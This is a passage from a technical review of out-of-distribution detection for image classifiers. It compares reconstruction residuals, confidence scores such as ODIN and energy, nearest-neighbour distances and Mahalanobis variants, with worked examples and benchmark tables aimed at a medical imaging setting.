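with the sign chosen here so that a high score means unfamiliar. An unfamiliar input with a small E_in can still have a high score if the outlier subspace reconstructs it even better.

Shen and colleagues train the subspaces and the classifier together. The loss decreases as each subspace reconstructs its own group more accurately, and it includes a penalty when a subspace reconstructs the other group with an error below a set margin. Another term penalizes directions shared between the subspaces. On ImageNet the margin is 5, so the penalty always applies, because the errors are squared distances between points inside a sphere of radius one and cannot exceed 4.

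The full method's average FPR95 was 4.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.0% for the next best method, and 36.3% on ImageNet. However, a comparison with the kernel PCA residual of Fang and colleagues shows that most of its advantage on ImageNet over a detector without outliers depends on retraining the backbone.

| Detector on ImageNet | Backbone | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel PCA with random features | Frozen | 48.6% | 87.5% |
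| RecOE, training only the subspaces | Frozen | 46.8% | 88.2% |
| RecOE with only the ID subspace | Retrained | 38.2% | 90.6% |
| Full RecOE | Retrained | 36.3% | 91.1% |

With a frozen backbone, RecOE lowers the FPR95 by less than two points. The second subspace contributes about the same amount when the backbone is retrained.

The choice of outliers also seems to matter. Shen and colleagues took theirs from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of photographs with many more categories. On the wildlife images of iNaturalist, RecOE's FPR95 was 7.9%, compared with 50.2% for kernel PCA. On Textures, RecOE's was 55.1% and kernel PCA's was 9.1%. A plausible reason is that the outliers include many plants and animals but few close-ups of surfaces. In a harder test, with 100 ImageNet classes as familiar data and 800 others as outliers, RecOE had a lower FPR95 than standard training with outliers but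 also a lower AUROC, 80.8% compared with 85.8%.

A hospital with only adult X-rays would have to find outliers elsewhere. Photographs are easy to collect but look nothing like a child's X-ray, and a subspace fitted to them may reconstruct that X-ray no better than the adult subspace does. Children's X-rays would be much more useful as outliers, but a hospital with enough of them could train a classifier to tell them from adult X-rays directly.

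## The case for scoring without reconstruction

Every detector described so far can miss an unfamiliar input that it reconstructs well. One way to avoid this is to score inputs without reconstructing them, which removes the need for an autoencoder. A detector can instead use a classifier's confidence in its answer, or measure how far an embedding lies from the training embeddings.

### Confidence scores

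Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest confidence score, the highest class probability, also called the maximum softmax probability. For logits f₁, …, f_C it is

p_max = max_c exp(f_c) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ),

and a low value means unfamiliar. It costs nothing beyond running the classifier. It can work because the classifier has learned which features distinguish the classes, and an unfamiliar image is less likely to match any one class fully. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and scenes as the OOD data, the AUROC was 95%.

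The probability a classifier assigns to its predicted class is a poor measure of confidence, but it can still help detect out-of-distribution inputs. In 2016, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average probability of 91%. Using this probability to separate digits from noise still gave an AUROC of 90%, because real digits usually scored even higher. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the score as a baseline that is not easy to beat.

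ODIN, from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, changes this score in two ways. It divides the logits by a large number T, the temperature, and it nudges each pixel of the image x by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score:

S(x) = max_c exp(f_c/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ/T), x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x)).

The final score is S(x̃). The nudge raises log S by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for familiar images, so the nudge widens the gap between their scores and those of unfamiliar images.

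At temperature T = 1, the score depends mostly on the gap between the highest logit and its closest rivals. As T grows, the ranking of inputs comes to depend on the gap between the highest logit and the average one. A higher temperature therefore helps when two familiar classes look alike. Liang and colleagues show a photograph of a dog whose "cat" logit is nearly as high as its "dog" logit, while its vehicle logits are far lower. They also show an unfamiliar image with one high logit and the rest close together. The table uses invented logits with the same pattern.

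| Score | Familiar dog: dog 10, cat 9, eight others 0 | Unfamiliar image: one class 6, nine others 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, T = 1 | 73% | 94% |
| Highest probability, T = 1,000 | 10.08% | 10.05% |
| Energy score | 10.3 | 6.1 |

At T = 1, the unfamiliar image scores as more familiar than the dog. The higher temperature reverses the order, although both probabilities are then close to 10%, the probability under a uniform guess.

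On a network trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN reduced the FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% for cropped images from Tiny ImageNet. The reduction was much smaller when the OOD images closely resembled the familiar ones. With 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes as familiar data and the other 20 as OOD data, the FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

ODIN also takes more computation than the plain probability. Each image needs a backward pass through the whole network and then another forward pass, so stored embeddings aren't enough. Liang and colleagues tuned T and ε on 1,000 held-out images from each OOD set. They report that the choice of OOD images for tuning hardly matters, but a hospital with only adult X-rays would still have to find some OOD images. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) modifies the method to avoid tuning on OOD data.

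The energy score, which earlier methods combined with a residual, has no such settings. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed it as a replacement for the highest probability. The two scores satisfy

log p_max = f_max − log Σ_c exp(f_c),

where the logarithm on the right is the energy score. Both terms on the right tend to be larger for familiar images, so subtracting one from the other discards useful information. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a familiar photograph and a house number had highest probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Over six OOD sets, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the energy score reduced the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. The AUROC rose by only one point, and it fell on Textures and on house numbers.

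Liu and colleagues argue that the energy score follows the density of the training data, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. Adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes its energy score by that number but leaves every class probability, and therefore the training loss, unchanged. The score works to the extent that networks happen to learn larger logits for familiar images.

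### When confidence should fail

All three scores depend on the embedding only through the logits, so they miss any change perpendicular to the classes' weight vectors. With many classes, the weight vectors can span most of the embedding space. With two classes, the highest probability depends only on f₁ − f₂, so in a 384-dimensional embedding it is unaffected by changes in 383 directions. The energy score is unaffected by changes in 382. Raising the temperature doesn't help, because with two classes it doesn't change how the highest probability ranks inputs. Di Salvo and colleagues used tumour-cell data with two classes (dividing cells and other cells), and the highest probability did no better than chance at detecting images from other scanners.

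Class imbalance makes this worse. Suppose 95% of the training films are healthy. If an unfamiliar film offers no evidence either way, a well-calibrated classifier should give it the base rate, a 95% probability of being healthy. A familiar film with early disease might get 70%, and this lower confidence would make it look more unfamiliar than the first film.

A frozen general-purpose backbone comes without a classifier for the hospital's diagnoses, so someone has to train one on its embeddings. If that classifier is too weak to tell the familiar classes apart, it will assign low probabilities to familiar films too, and a low probability no longer suggests that a film is unfamiliar.

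Overconfidence is the most basic weakness, and it affects even good classifiers. The logits grow roughly in proportion to the length of the embedding. If a film has a gap of 2 between its two logits, its highest probability is 88%. An embedding ten times as long in the same direction has a gap of about 20 and a probability of almost 100%, even though it may lie far from all the training data. Its energy score will usually rise too.

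### Distance to the nearest neighbours

A distance score compares the embedding with the training embeddings directly. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every embedding to unit length, u = z/‖z‖, and use the distance to the k-th nearest training embedding:

r_k(u) = ‖u − u₍ₖ₎‖,

where u₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest. A large distance means unfamiliar. The method needs no labels and makes no assumption about the shape of the data. Under the assumption that unfamiliar embeddings are spread evenly over the regions where familiar ones are rare, Sun and colleagues prove that thresholding r_k gives the same decisions as the best possible classifier based on a nearest-neighbour estimate of the density.

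Scaling embeddings to unit length is essential. On ImageNet, with a network trained using a contrastive loss, it lowered the FPR95 by 61 points. Without it, familiar embeddings are longer and so lie further from one another, which means a short unfamiliar embedding can have closer neighbours than a familiar one does. The same difference in length made the plain PCA residual less effective.

The choice of k also matters. Sun and colleagues selected 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. A large k reduces the effect of chance neighbours, but it can make rare kinds of familiar input look unfamiliar. If the training set has 30 films of patients with a particular implant and k is 50, a new film of this kind won't have 50 similar neighbours, and the detector may flag it.

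### Distance to the nearest class

The Mahalanobis distance summarizes the training data instead of storing it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the version that READ-MD uses as its first signal, the distance to the nearest class mean μ_c with one covariance matrix Σ for all classes. This assumes that each class is Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance. Lee and colleagues justify the assumption by a link to the classifier. Expanding the distance to class c, (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c), gives

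zᵀΣ⁻¹z − 2(w_cᵀz + b_c), where w_c = Σ⁻¹μ_c and b_c = −½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

If the embeddings in each class are Gaussian with a shared covariance Σ, and the classes are equally common, the probability of class c given an embedding z is proportional to exp(w_cᵀz + b_c), which is the form of a softmax classifier. The term zᵀΣ⁻¹z is the same for every class, so it cancels from the probabilities but remains in the Mahalanobis distance. This term grows with the square of the embedding's length, while the logits grow only linearly, so a very long embedding gets a large distance however confident the classifier is.

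A softmax classifier doesn't imply that the embeddings are Gaussian, since data with many other distributions can also lead to one. Sun and colleagues ran a standard test of normality on each class's embeddings, and it rejected the assumption. With enough data, such tests reject normality even when the deviations are small, so how well the score works is more useful evidence.

In an early test, the distance alone beat the highest probability but needed additions to beat ODIN. Lee and colleagues used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as OOD data. The distance on the last layer's embedding had an FPR95 of 45.5%, compared with 67.5% for the highest probability and 13.5% for ODIN. Nudging the pixels as ODIN does lowered the distance's FPR95 to 7.7%, and also combining distances from several layers lowered it to 3.6%.

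#### One embedding, two distances

The two distances can lead to opposite conclusions about the same input. Suppose one class has the training embeddings (5, 0), (4, 3) and (4, −3), and another has (−5, 0), (−4, 3) and (−4, −3). The class means are (4.33, 0) and (−4.33, 0). The deviations from these means have a variance of 0.222 horizontally and 6 vertically, with no covariance.

The class mean nearest to the new embedding (3, 4) is (4.33, 0), at a Mahalanobis distance of 1.33²/0.222 + 4²/6 = 8 + 2.67 ≈ 10.7. Scaled to unit length, the embedding is (0.6, 0.8), and its nearest neighbour is (0.8, 0.6), at a distance of √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28. The table also includes a second new embedding, (8, 6), and uses k = 1.

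| Embedding | Nearest neighbour at unit length | Mahalanobis distance | Mahalanobis distance at unit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any training embedding | 0.63 (ignoring itself) | 2 | 2 |
| (3, 4) | 0.28 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| (8, 6) | 0 | 66.5 | 2 |

Neighbour-based scoring rates (3, 4) as more familiar than the training data. Mahalanobis distance rates it as clearly unfamiliar, because familiar embeddings hardly vary horizontally. Neither score is obviously right. The three embeddings of each class lie on an arc of a circle, and so does (3, 4), but a Gaussian models the arc as a flat ellipse. The embedding (8, 6) points in a familiar direction but is twice as long as any training embedding. Scaling to unit length removes that difference and makes it look entirely ordinary.

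#### Subtracting a background distance

Mahalanobis distance performs worse on near-OOD data. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) split the distance into contributions from each eigenvector of Σ, using a network trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. CIFAR-10 images had larger contributions than CIFAR-100 images along the 120 directions with the most variance. Along the other directions, the two groups had similar contributions, so those directions added only noise.

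Their remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀:

min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) − (z − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ₀).

The two Gaussians are nearly identical along directions where the classes don't differ, so their contributions cancel. The AUROC rose from 75% to 81%. The gains were larger for pretrained networks that had not trained on the familiar data, as is usual with a frozen backbone. For a vision transformer on the same task, the AUROC rose from 67.2% to 79.9%. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the plain distance reached 94.4% and the relative distance 93.1%, so the correction no longer helped.

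The covariance matrix may also be a source of error. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that adjusting it raised the average AUROC over four near-OOD tests from 68.8% to 79.8%.

### Mahalanobis++ and embedding length

Mahalanobis distance works very well on some networks and poorly on others that classify just as accurately. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) traces much of this difference to the norms of the embeddings.

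In high dimensions, Gaussian data have nearly constant length. If z has mean μ and covariance Σ, then ‖z‖² has mean tr(Σ) + ‖μ‖², where tr(Σ) is the sum of the eigenvalues of Σ, and variance 2tr(Σ²) + 4μᵀΣμ. With 1,024 independent entries of mean zero and variance one, ‖z‖² has mean 1,024 and standard deviation about 45, so lengths vary by only about 2%. Müller and Hein found that lengths vary much more in SwinV2-B, a vision transformer with 1,024-dimensional embeddings, both within and between classes.

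Variation in embedding length breaks both assumptions of the method. Within a class, a few very long embeddings give the distribution heavier tails than a Gaussian. Classes with longer embeddings also spread out more, so a shared covariance matrix is too wide for some classes and too narrow for others.

Embeddings with a small norm can get low Mahalanobis distances whether or not they are familiar. A familiar embedding with 1,024 entries has an average squared distance of about 1,024 from its own class mean, since each direction contributes 1. An all-zero embedding has a squared distance of μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c from class c. If that is 400 for some class, the all-zero embedding scores as far more familiar than a typical training image. Plain images often produce embeddings with a small norm, which may explain why the distance misses some images of noise or a single colour that should be easy to detect.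 Across 17 tests with such images, it accepted at least 10% of the images in 5 tests with one network, 10 with another and 14 with a third.

Mahalanobis++ scales every embedding to unit length before computing the class means, the covariance matrix and the distance. With this scaling, all three networks passed all 17 tests. For SwinV2-B, a measure of how far each class's variances differ from the shared ones fell from 0.26 to 0.12, and the embeddings became closer to Gaussian.

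Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet classifiers on five OOD sets. The table gives the average FPR95 for all of them and for two individual networks. The ViT-B in the last column was trained with heavy augmentation and regularization, and its embedding lengths were already distributed roughly as they would be under a Gaussian.

| Score | All 44 | SwinV2-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 52.7% | 43.4% | 46.5% |
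| Energy | 53.0% | 35.5% | 33.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% | 40.0% | 54.3% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 35.7% | 26.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 41.6% | 25.7% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 36.9% | 30.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis at unit length | 38.9% | 30.6% | 31.5% |

Scaling embeddings to unit length, as Mahalanobis++ does, improved the plain Mahalanobis distance on 41 of the 44 networks. Mahalanobis++ was the best method tested on 30 of them, and it beat nearest neighbours on all 44, although both use unit-length embeddings. This suggests that class means and covariance weights provide information that neighbour distances lack. The advantage also held on CIFAR-100, where Mahalanobis++ had an average FPR95 of 44.1% over eight networks, compared with 50.9% for nearest neighbours and 52.5% for the plain distance.

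This is the strongest evidence for scoring without reconstruction, but all 44 networks were trained to classify the same ImageNet classes that served as familiar data. A hospital's frozen backbone has usually not been trained on the hospital's diagnoses, so its embeddings may not form clusters as clear.

### How geometry affects the distance

*Dissecting Mahalanobis* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) compares 15 networks, including some of this kind, which were trained on a larger collection of photographs but not fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table gives the average FPR95 on five OOD sets for two of these, a fine-tuned version of the first, and all 15 networks.

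| Network | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, not fine-tuned | 53.2% | 57.7% | 39.8% |
| EVA02, not fine-tuned | 56.5% | 50.6% | 36.7% |
| ViT, fine-tuned | 35.7% | 38.7% | 37.6% |
| All 15 | 41.5% | 39.2% | 37.5% |

The relative distance helps most without fine-tuning, as Ren and colleagues also found. Unit-length scaling lowers the average by about two points, a much smaller improvement than in the 44-network test, and makes both ViTs worse.

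Janiak and colleagues make the scaling adjustable by replacing the embedding z with z/‖z‖^β, which changes its length to ‖z‖^(1−β) and keeps its direction. Setting β = 0 gives the plain Mahalanobis distance, and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. With the best β for each network and OOD set, the average FPR95 was 35.8%, but finding that β requires the OOD data. A regression that predicts β from the geometry of the familiar embeddings reached 37.5%. It explained only a quarter of the variation in the best β and required other OOD sets for training.

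Janiak and colleagues also looked for properties of the familiar embeddings that predict how well detection works. The best predictor was the product of two measurements, local intrinsic dimension and within-class slope. Local intrinsic dimension estimates the number of directions in which an embedding's near neighbours spread out, and the within-class slope describes how fast the eigenvalues of Σ shrink from largest to smallest. The absolute value of the product had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the FPR95 of the plain distance, so a smaller value went with better detection. They examined many measurements before choosing this product, so the correlation may be weaker for new networks. Classification accuracy did not reliably predict how well detection works.

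Their analysis by direction complicates the account from Ren and colleagues. For the ViT without fine-tuning, detection was best when the distance used only the half of the directions with the least variance, while for other networks the best detection required nearly all of them.

### What a distance adds, and what it needs

A good argument for using distance scores instead of reconstruction error is that a distance in the full embedding space also covers the directions that the autoencoder reproduces. It can therefore detect a point like (30, 30) in the earlier table, which has no reconstruction error.

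Mahalanobis distance is also simpler. It needs only the class means and a covariance matrix, all computed from simple averages, whereas MaRS needs a covariance matrix of the same size and a trained autoencoder. Without an autoencoder, there is no bottleneck or training schedule to choose and no variation between training runs.

Scaling embeddings to unit length loses a little of this advantage. It maps (3, 3) and (30, 30) to the same point, so Mahalanobis++ scores them the same. But Mahalanobis++ misses only changes along the embedding's own direction, while a linear autoencoder with a bottleneck of 128 misses changes in 128 directions.

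Di Salvo and colleagues reply that class-based distances need labels, which in medicine are often scarce or noisy, and that disease categories often have no clear boundary. The need for labels is a limitation for a hospital with thousands of undiagnosed films, but a single Gaussian can be fitted to all the training data without them. Janiak and colleagues also found that networks trained with CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, place unfamiliar images far from familiar ones regardless of class. A single Gaussian should do worse when the classes form separate clusters, as with distances inside the bottleneck.

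Nearest-neighbour scoring needs no labels, but it needs stored training embeddings, which Fang and colleagues measured at 20 GiB. This is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a small sample of the embeddings can work as well as the full set. Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the ImageNet embeddings, reduced k from 1,000 to 10, and got an average FPR95 of 54.3%, compared with 54.7% for the full set. Keeping 1% would cut the 20 GiB to about 0.2 GiB.

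High dimensionality could still be a problem for nearest-neighbour scoring. If all 384 entries of an embedding were independent and equally variable, the distances between random pairs would differ by only about 4%, and the nearest neighbour would be hardly closer than any other point. Real embeddings vary mainly along far fewer directions, which is probably why the method works even with 2,048 entries.

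Covariance matrices are harder to estimate in higher dimensions. If the data are Gaussian with a single mean, inverting a covariance matrix estimated from the 1,535 skin images in the smallest test of MaRS makes the squared distances of new in-distribution images too large, by about 34% on average for 384-dimensional embeddings and about 100% for 768-dimensional ones. An equal error in every direction wouldn't affect the ranking, but the errors are largest in directions where the sample underestimates the variance. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly describes relative Mahalanobis distance as less effective in high dimensions because correlations are difficult to estimate.

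Di Salvo and colleagues found that Mahalanobis++ generally got worse on chest X-rays and skin images when they moved from backbones that produce 384-dimensional embeddings to larger ones that produce 768-dimensional embeddings, while MaRS maintained its performance. They attribute the decline to unreliable covariance estimates. That explanation is incomplete, because MaRS inverts a covariance matrix of the same size, estimated from the same number of images. If residuals are easier to model than whole embeddings, it must be because of what the autoencoder removes.

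## Whether unfamiliar inputs deviate where familiar ones barely vary

The choice between plain length and covariance weighting depends on where unfamiliar inputs deviate. For each eigenvector uᵢ of the residual covariance, this can be expressed as an energy ratio,

ρᵢ = E_OOD[(uᵢᵀr)²] / E_ID[(uᵢᵀr)²],

the average squared deviation of unfamiliar inputs along uᵢ divided by that of familiar inputs.

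Suppose the residuals of familiar inputs are Gaussian across 384 directions. Of these, 128 are noisy, with a variance of 2.7 each, and hold 90% of the total variance. The other 256 are quiet, with a variance of 0.15 each. The last two columns show how much higher each score is on average for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, in standard deviations of that score on familiar inputs.

| Energy ratio, noisy directions | Energy ratio, quiet directions | Squared length | Weighted score |
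|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 1.97 | 2.5 | 9.9 |
| 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 1.97 | 1.20 | 7.9 | 6.3 |

Weighting does better than plain length even in the middle row, so unfamiliar inputs only need to deviate about as much in the quiet directions, relative to familiar inputs, as they do elsewhere. Plain length does better only when the relative deviation is clearly larger in the noisy directions.

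### The residuals of tumour cells

Di Salvo and colleagues measured these ratios for one pair of datasets, with MIDOG (images of cells from tumour slides) as the ID data and FNAC (images of breast cells collected with a fine needle) as the OOD data. They estimated the residual covariance on MIDOG's training images, then measured the average squared deviation along each eigenvector for MIDOG's test images and for FNAC. Using MIDOG's test images was a good choice, because variances underestimated from the training images then can't inflate the ratios.

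Di Salvo and colleagues split the directions into two groups and averaged the energy ratio over each. The first group explains the first 90% of the residual variance and contains fewer than a third of the directions. The second contains the remaining, low-variance directions, and its average was 1.64 times larger. The two ratios in the first row of the table differ by the same factor, so a difference of this size could matter a great deal.

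However, the factor doesn't determine the ratios, which could be 1.2 and 1.97, or 10 and 16.4. In the second case, either score would detect almost every OOD image. The second case seems closer to the truth. On the far-OOD data, which combine FNAC with images of cervical cells, the plain length of the autoencoder's residual had an AUROC of 99.87% and MaRS had 99.98%. The other four detectors that use only embeddings all scored at least 99.89%. The analysis therefore explains an advantage on a task with very little room for improvement. Di Salvo and colleagues report no such analysis for images from other scanners, where weighting raised the AUROC by about seven points.

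The average also doesn't show how the ratios are spread. If the noisy directions averaged a ratio of 1, all 256 quiet directions could have a ratio of 1.64, or 250 of the 256 could have a ratio of 1 and the other six a ratio of about 28. Di Salvo and colleagues describe the deviations as persistent across the low-variance directions, which favours the first possibility, but they don't give a measure of spread.

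### Older evidence from whole embeddings

There is older and broader evidence on the same question for the Mahalanobis distance of an embedding. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, computed the distance to the nearest class mean using only some of the eigenvectors, which they call a partial Mahalanobis distance. They used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as the OOD data, and numbered the eigenvectors from most to least variance.

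| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 512 directions | 93.92% |
| Directions 10 to 512 | 94.05% |
| Directions 1 to 9, with about 70% of the variance | 88.09% |
| Plain distance from the mean | 89.33% |

Dropping the nine highest-variance directions did not make detection worse, even though a classifier using only those nine was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all 512. A classifier using the other 503 was 20.5% accurate. Kamoi and Kobayashi conclude that the distance relies on information that the classifier hardly uses. This could also explain why adding ODIN, which does use the classifier's outputs, usually improved their detector.

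The comparison favors the low-variance directions because there are 503 of them and only nine high-variance ones. If every direction had the same energy ratio, the separation in standard deviations would grow with the square root of the number of directions, so it would be √(503/9) ≈ 7.5 times as large for the larger set. The result shows that the low-variance directions are enough for detection, but not that each of them is more useful than a high-variance one.

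Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, provide evidence that is harder to explain by numbers alone. They fitted a Gaussian to a pretrained network's embeddings of images of flawless products from MVTec and scored new images by Mahalanobis distance. They kept either the principal components with the most variance or those with the least (negated PCA). The table shows the average AUROC at the network's best layer.

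| Components kept | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 272 | 96.7% |
| Largest, holding 99% of the variance | 93.4% |
| Largest, holding 95% | 87.1% |
| Smallest, holding 1% | 96.1% |
| Smallest, holding 0.1% | 94.5% |
| Smallest, holding 0.01% (about 16 components) | 89.6% |

Discarding the lowest-variance components, which together held 1% of the variance, lowered the AUROC by 3.3 points, compared with 0.6 points for discarding the components that held the other 99%. Even 16 components with a ten-thousandth of the variance detected most defects. At the same layer, the plain distance from the mean had an AUROC of 82.9%, and dividing each entry by its own standard deviation raised this only to 85.1%. Most of the benefit of weighting therefore came from accounting for correlations between entries, which this scaling ignores.

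#### Quiet directions as rules

Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2021), in *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain why directions in which familiar embeddings barely vary might be so useful. They define an invariant as a function of the embedding that equals zero for every training input but can take other values elsewhere. If all the training images show upright pentagons of different colours, orientation is an invariant, so a tilted pentagon is unfamiliar. Colour isn't an invariant because it varies across the training images, so a new colour doesn't make a pentagon unfamiliar.

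Real data rarely satisfy such rules exactly, so Doorenbos and colleagues look for functions whose average squared value is as small as possible. If the functions are linear plus a constant, and their gradients have length one and are perpendicular to each other, the solutions are the principal components in order of increasing variance. Dividing each squared value by its average over the training data, which is the component's variance, and summing the results gives the squared Mahalanobis distance. On this view, dividing by the variance weights each rule by how strictly the training data obey it.

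Four experiments added components to the distance one at a time. When the least variable components were added first, performance levelled off once the included components held as little as 3% of the variance. When the most variable were added first, performance kept rising until the included components held over 80%.

The theory also implies that more varied training data have fewer regularities for an unfamiliar input to violate. When Doorenbos and colleagues trained on more CIFAR-10 classes, their detector flagged fewer images from a held-out class but kept flagging house numbers and handwritten digits. They regard this as correct behaviour and don't count CIFAR-100 images as OOD for a detector trained on all of CIFAR-10 without labels. That choice excludes many of the near-OOD cases in which low-variance directions might fail.

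### Later results

Several later detectors also treat deviation outside the main subspace as a sign of unfamiliarity, but they differ on whether the directions outside it need different weights. *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes OOD embeddings as tending to occupy these low-variance directions. *Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition* (2026) combines embeddings from several kinds of input, uses their lowest-variance components, and gives more weight to deviations where the variance is smaller. *SubspaceAD* (2026), a defect detector, assumes the noise is equal in every direction outside the high-variance subspace, and uses the unweighted length of the part of the embedding that lies there.

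Gula and Bertoldo (2023), in *Gaussian Image Anomaly Detection with Greedy Eigencomponent Selection*, disagree more fundamentally, concluding that a component's variance is unrelated to its usefulness. They divided each component by its standard deviation, then built a detector for MVTec by repeatedly adding whichever component raised the AUROC most. The components chosen early came from all parts of the variance range, in an order that looked random for most products. Thirty to forty components chosen this way detected defects better than any number of the highest- or lowest-variance components.

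The main experiment deliberately chose components by their performance on the test images. MVTec has only about 115 test images per product, so among hundreds of components, some will separate defective products from flawless ones by chance. These components would be scattered across the variance range. When Gula and Bertoldo chose components using one type of defect and tested them on others, most of the advantage disappeared.

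They measured usefulness after dividing by the standard deviation, so a lack of any relation would mean that quiet and noisy directions are equally informative relative to their ID variance. Weighting still wins in that case, which is the middle row of the first table. Their conclusion is therefore an argument against negated PCA, which discards the noisy directions altogether, but not an argument for plain length.

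Jiang, Bertoldo and Decencière (2023), in *Heuristic Hyperparameter Choice for Image Anomaly Detection*, found that the best number of low-variance components to keep varied with the product and the layer. None of the rules they tried for choosing that number worked reliably, though the most promising used artificial defects. Covariance weighting avoids this choice by keeping every component.

The directions a classifier ignores may also be high-variance ones, although Kamoi and Kobayashi's explanation might suggest that they are the low-variance ones. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) examines the direction in which an embedding can move without changing any class probability. This direction aligns with many high-variance principal components, especially the largest. Weighting may therefore reduce the influence of some of the information a classifier doesn't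 use.

### Shifts along noisy directions

Ren and colleagues provide the clearest counterexample on embeddings. In their experiment, unfamiliar CIFAR-10 images differed from familiar CIFAR-100 images along the 120 directions with the most variance. They also simulated Gaussian data in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs had different means in one direction and identical distributions in the rest. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 83.13% on this data, although that one direction alone separated the two groups perfectly.

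In both cases, the problem is how much noise the uninformative directions add to the total. If 120 of 384 directions have the same energy ratio above 1 and the other 264 have a ratio of exactly 1, including the 264 multiplies the weighted score's separation by √(120/384) ≈ 0.56. Plain length loses much less separation if inputs vary little along those 264 directions, because they add little to its total.

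In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions without ink marks and treated photographs with ink as OOD. Lesions are reddish, and Mahalanobis distance detected red ink better than black ink by about 31 AUROC points. They found a similar effect on chest X-rays when they trained classifiers to detect enlarged hearts and added small squares to the films. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones, but darkening the hearts in the training films reversed this.

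Most of the 40 detectors did worse when a mark's colour was unlike the lesion's. On the real skin images, detectors based on hidden-layer embeddings lost an average of 7.1 points of AUROC, compared with 1.5 for those that use the classifier's final layers. Anthony and colleagues suggest that colour moves an embedding along high-variance directions, to which Mahalanobis distance gives less weight. To test this, they measured how well each principal component separated marks similar in colour to the lesion from dissimilar ones, and found a rank correlation of 0.47 between this separation and the component's variance.

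The correlation is moderate, and it concerns where red ink differs from black ink, not where black ink differs from clean skin. Results from other detectors also weaken the explanation. In tests on ink-marked pills and metal nuts, Mahalanobis distance lost 7.3 points on dissimilar colours, while nearest neighbours, which doesn't divide by the variance, lost 20.6. These tests had only 16 and 18 OOD images, so the figures are rough. Anthony and colleagues also narrowed the gap on skin images by removing the five components most sensitive to colour. Removing a component reduces its weight to zero, so this remedy is hard to reconcile with the claim that too little weight caused the gap.

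These results are good evidence that an easily visible change can be hard to detect in an embedding. They are weaker evidence for scoring by unweighted length, because neither study compares weighted and unweighted lengths of an autoencoder's residuals.

### Quiet directions that hold only noise

With few images, some directions look quiet only by chance. Suppose the true residual variance is σ² in all d directions and we estimate the covariance from n images. A standard result about large random matrices, the Marchenko–Pastur law, puts nearly all the estimated eigenvalues between

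σ²(1 − √(d/n))² and σ²(1 + √(d/n))².

With 384 directions and the 1,535 skin images in the smallest MaRS test, the estimated variances range from about 0.25σ² to 2.25σ². The weights then differ by up to a factor of nine, even though all directions are equally noisy. With 20,000 images, they would differ by less than a factor of two.

The effect on ranking is smaller than one might expect from these numbers. For Gaussian residuals and a shift in a random direction, the shift's average contribution to the score grows by a factor of 1/(1 − d/n), and the standard deviation of the ID scores grows by a factor of (1 − d/n)^(−3/2). The separation, measured in standard deviations, is therefore multiplied by √(1 − d/n), a drop of about 13% for the skin images. With 768-dimensional embeddings, the drop would be about 29%.

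Thresholds degrade more, as Rippel and colleagues found when they set them using the chi-squared distribution instead of held-out images. MVTec has only about 240 training images per product. The table shows results for a smaller network with a target false-alarm rate of 4.6%, after they enlarged the training sets with altered copies of the images.

| Components kept | Actual false-alarm rate | AUROC |
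|---|---|---|
| Largest, holding 99% of the variance | 10.1% | 90.3% |
| All | 19.3% | 93.2% |
| Smallest, holding 1% | 29.8% | 93.7% |

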